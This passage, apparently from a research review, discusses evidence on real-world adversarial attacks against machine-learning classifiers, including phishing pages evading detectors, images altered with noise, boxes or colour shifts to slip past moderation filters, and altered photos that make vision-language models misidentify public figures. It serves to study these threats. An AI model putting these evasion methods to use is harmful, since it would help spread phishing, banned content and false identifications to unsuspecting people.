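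Participants also saw real pages from the security company's sample, and recognised these as phishing more often than they did ordinary phishing pages. The criminals' changes therefore seem to have made the pages fool fewer people. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people browsing at home.

Sellers of pornography and other banned content face a similar trade-off. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studies real pictures that advertise illicit services and evade automatic filters. The advertisers add noise, transparent boxes, altered colours or odd shapes. These changes are much larger than those in most research on adversarial images, but a customer must still be able to see what the picture offers and read how to get it.

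*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) found that basic image transformations can still break the commercial moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. People who post banned text use similar tricks. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) collects 5,002 harmful texts that got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them.

None of these collections gives a success rate for real attackers. *EvoHarmBench* contains only texts that got through, and nobody knows how many the platforms blocked. Collections of reported phishing pages have the opposite gap, because they leave out pages that nobody reported. A controlled test avoids both problems, but the researchers must choose the attacks. In *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), easy and realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by only 3 to 10 per cent, and some detectors were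 immune to the most realistic changes.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that other publications describe as real-world attacks, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In one recurring type, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites a lack of concrete evidence that intruders have used gradients.

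Vision-language models may give attackers a better reason to use subtle changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered pictures of public figures so that commercial models identified them as other people chosen by the attacker. Someone who sees such a picture online and asks a model who is in it would have little reason to distrust the answer unless the alteration was obvious. But that person has no original to compare it with, so even here the change can be visible as long as it looks harmless.
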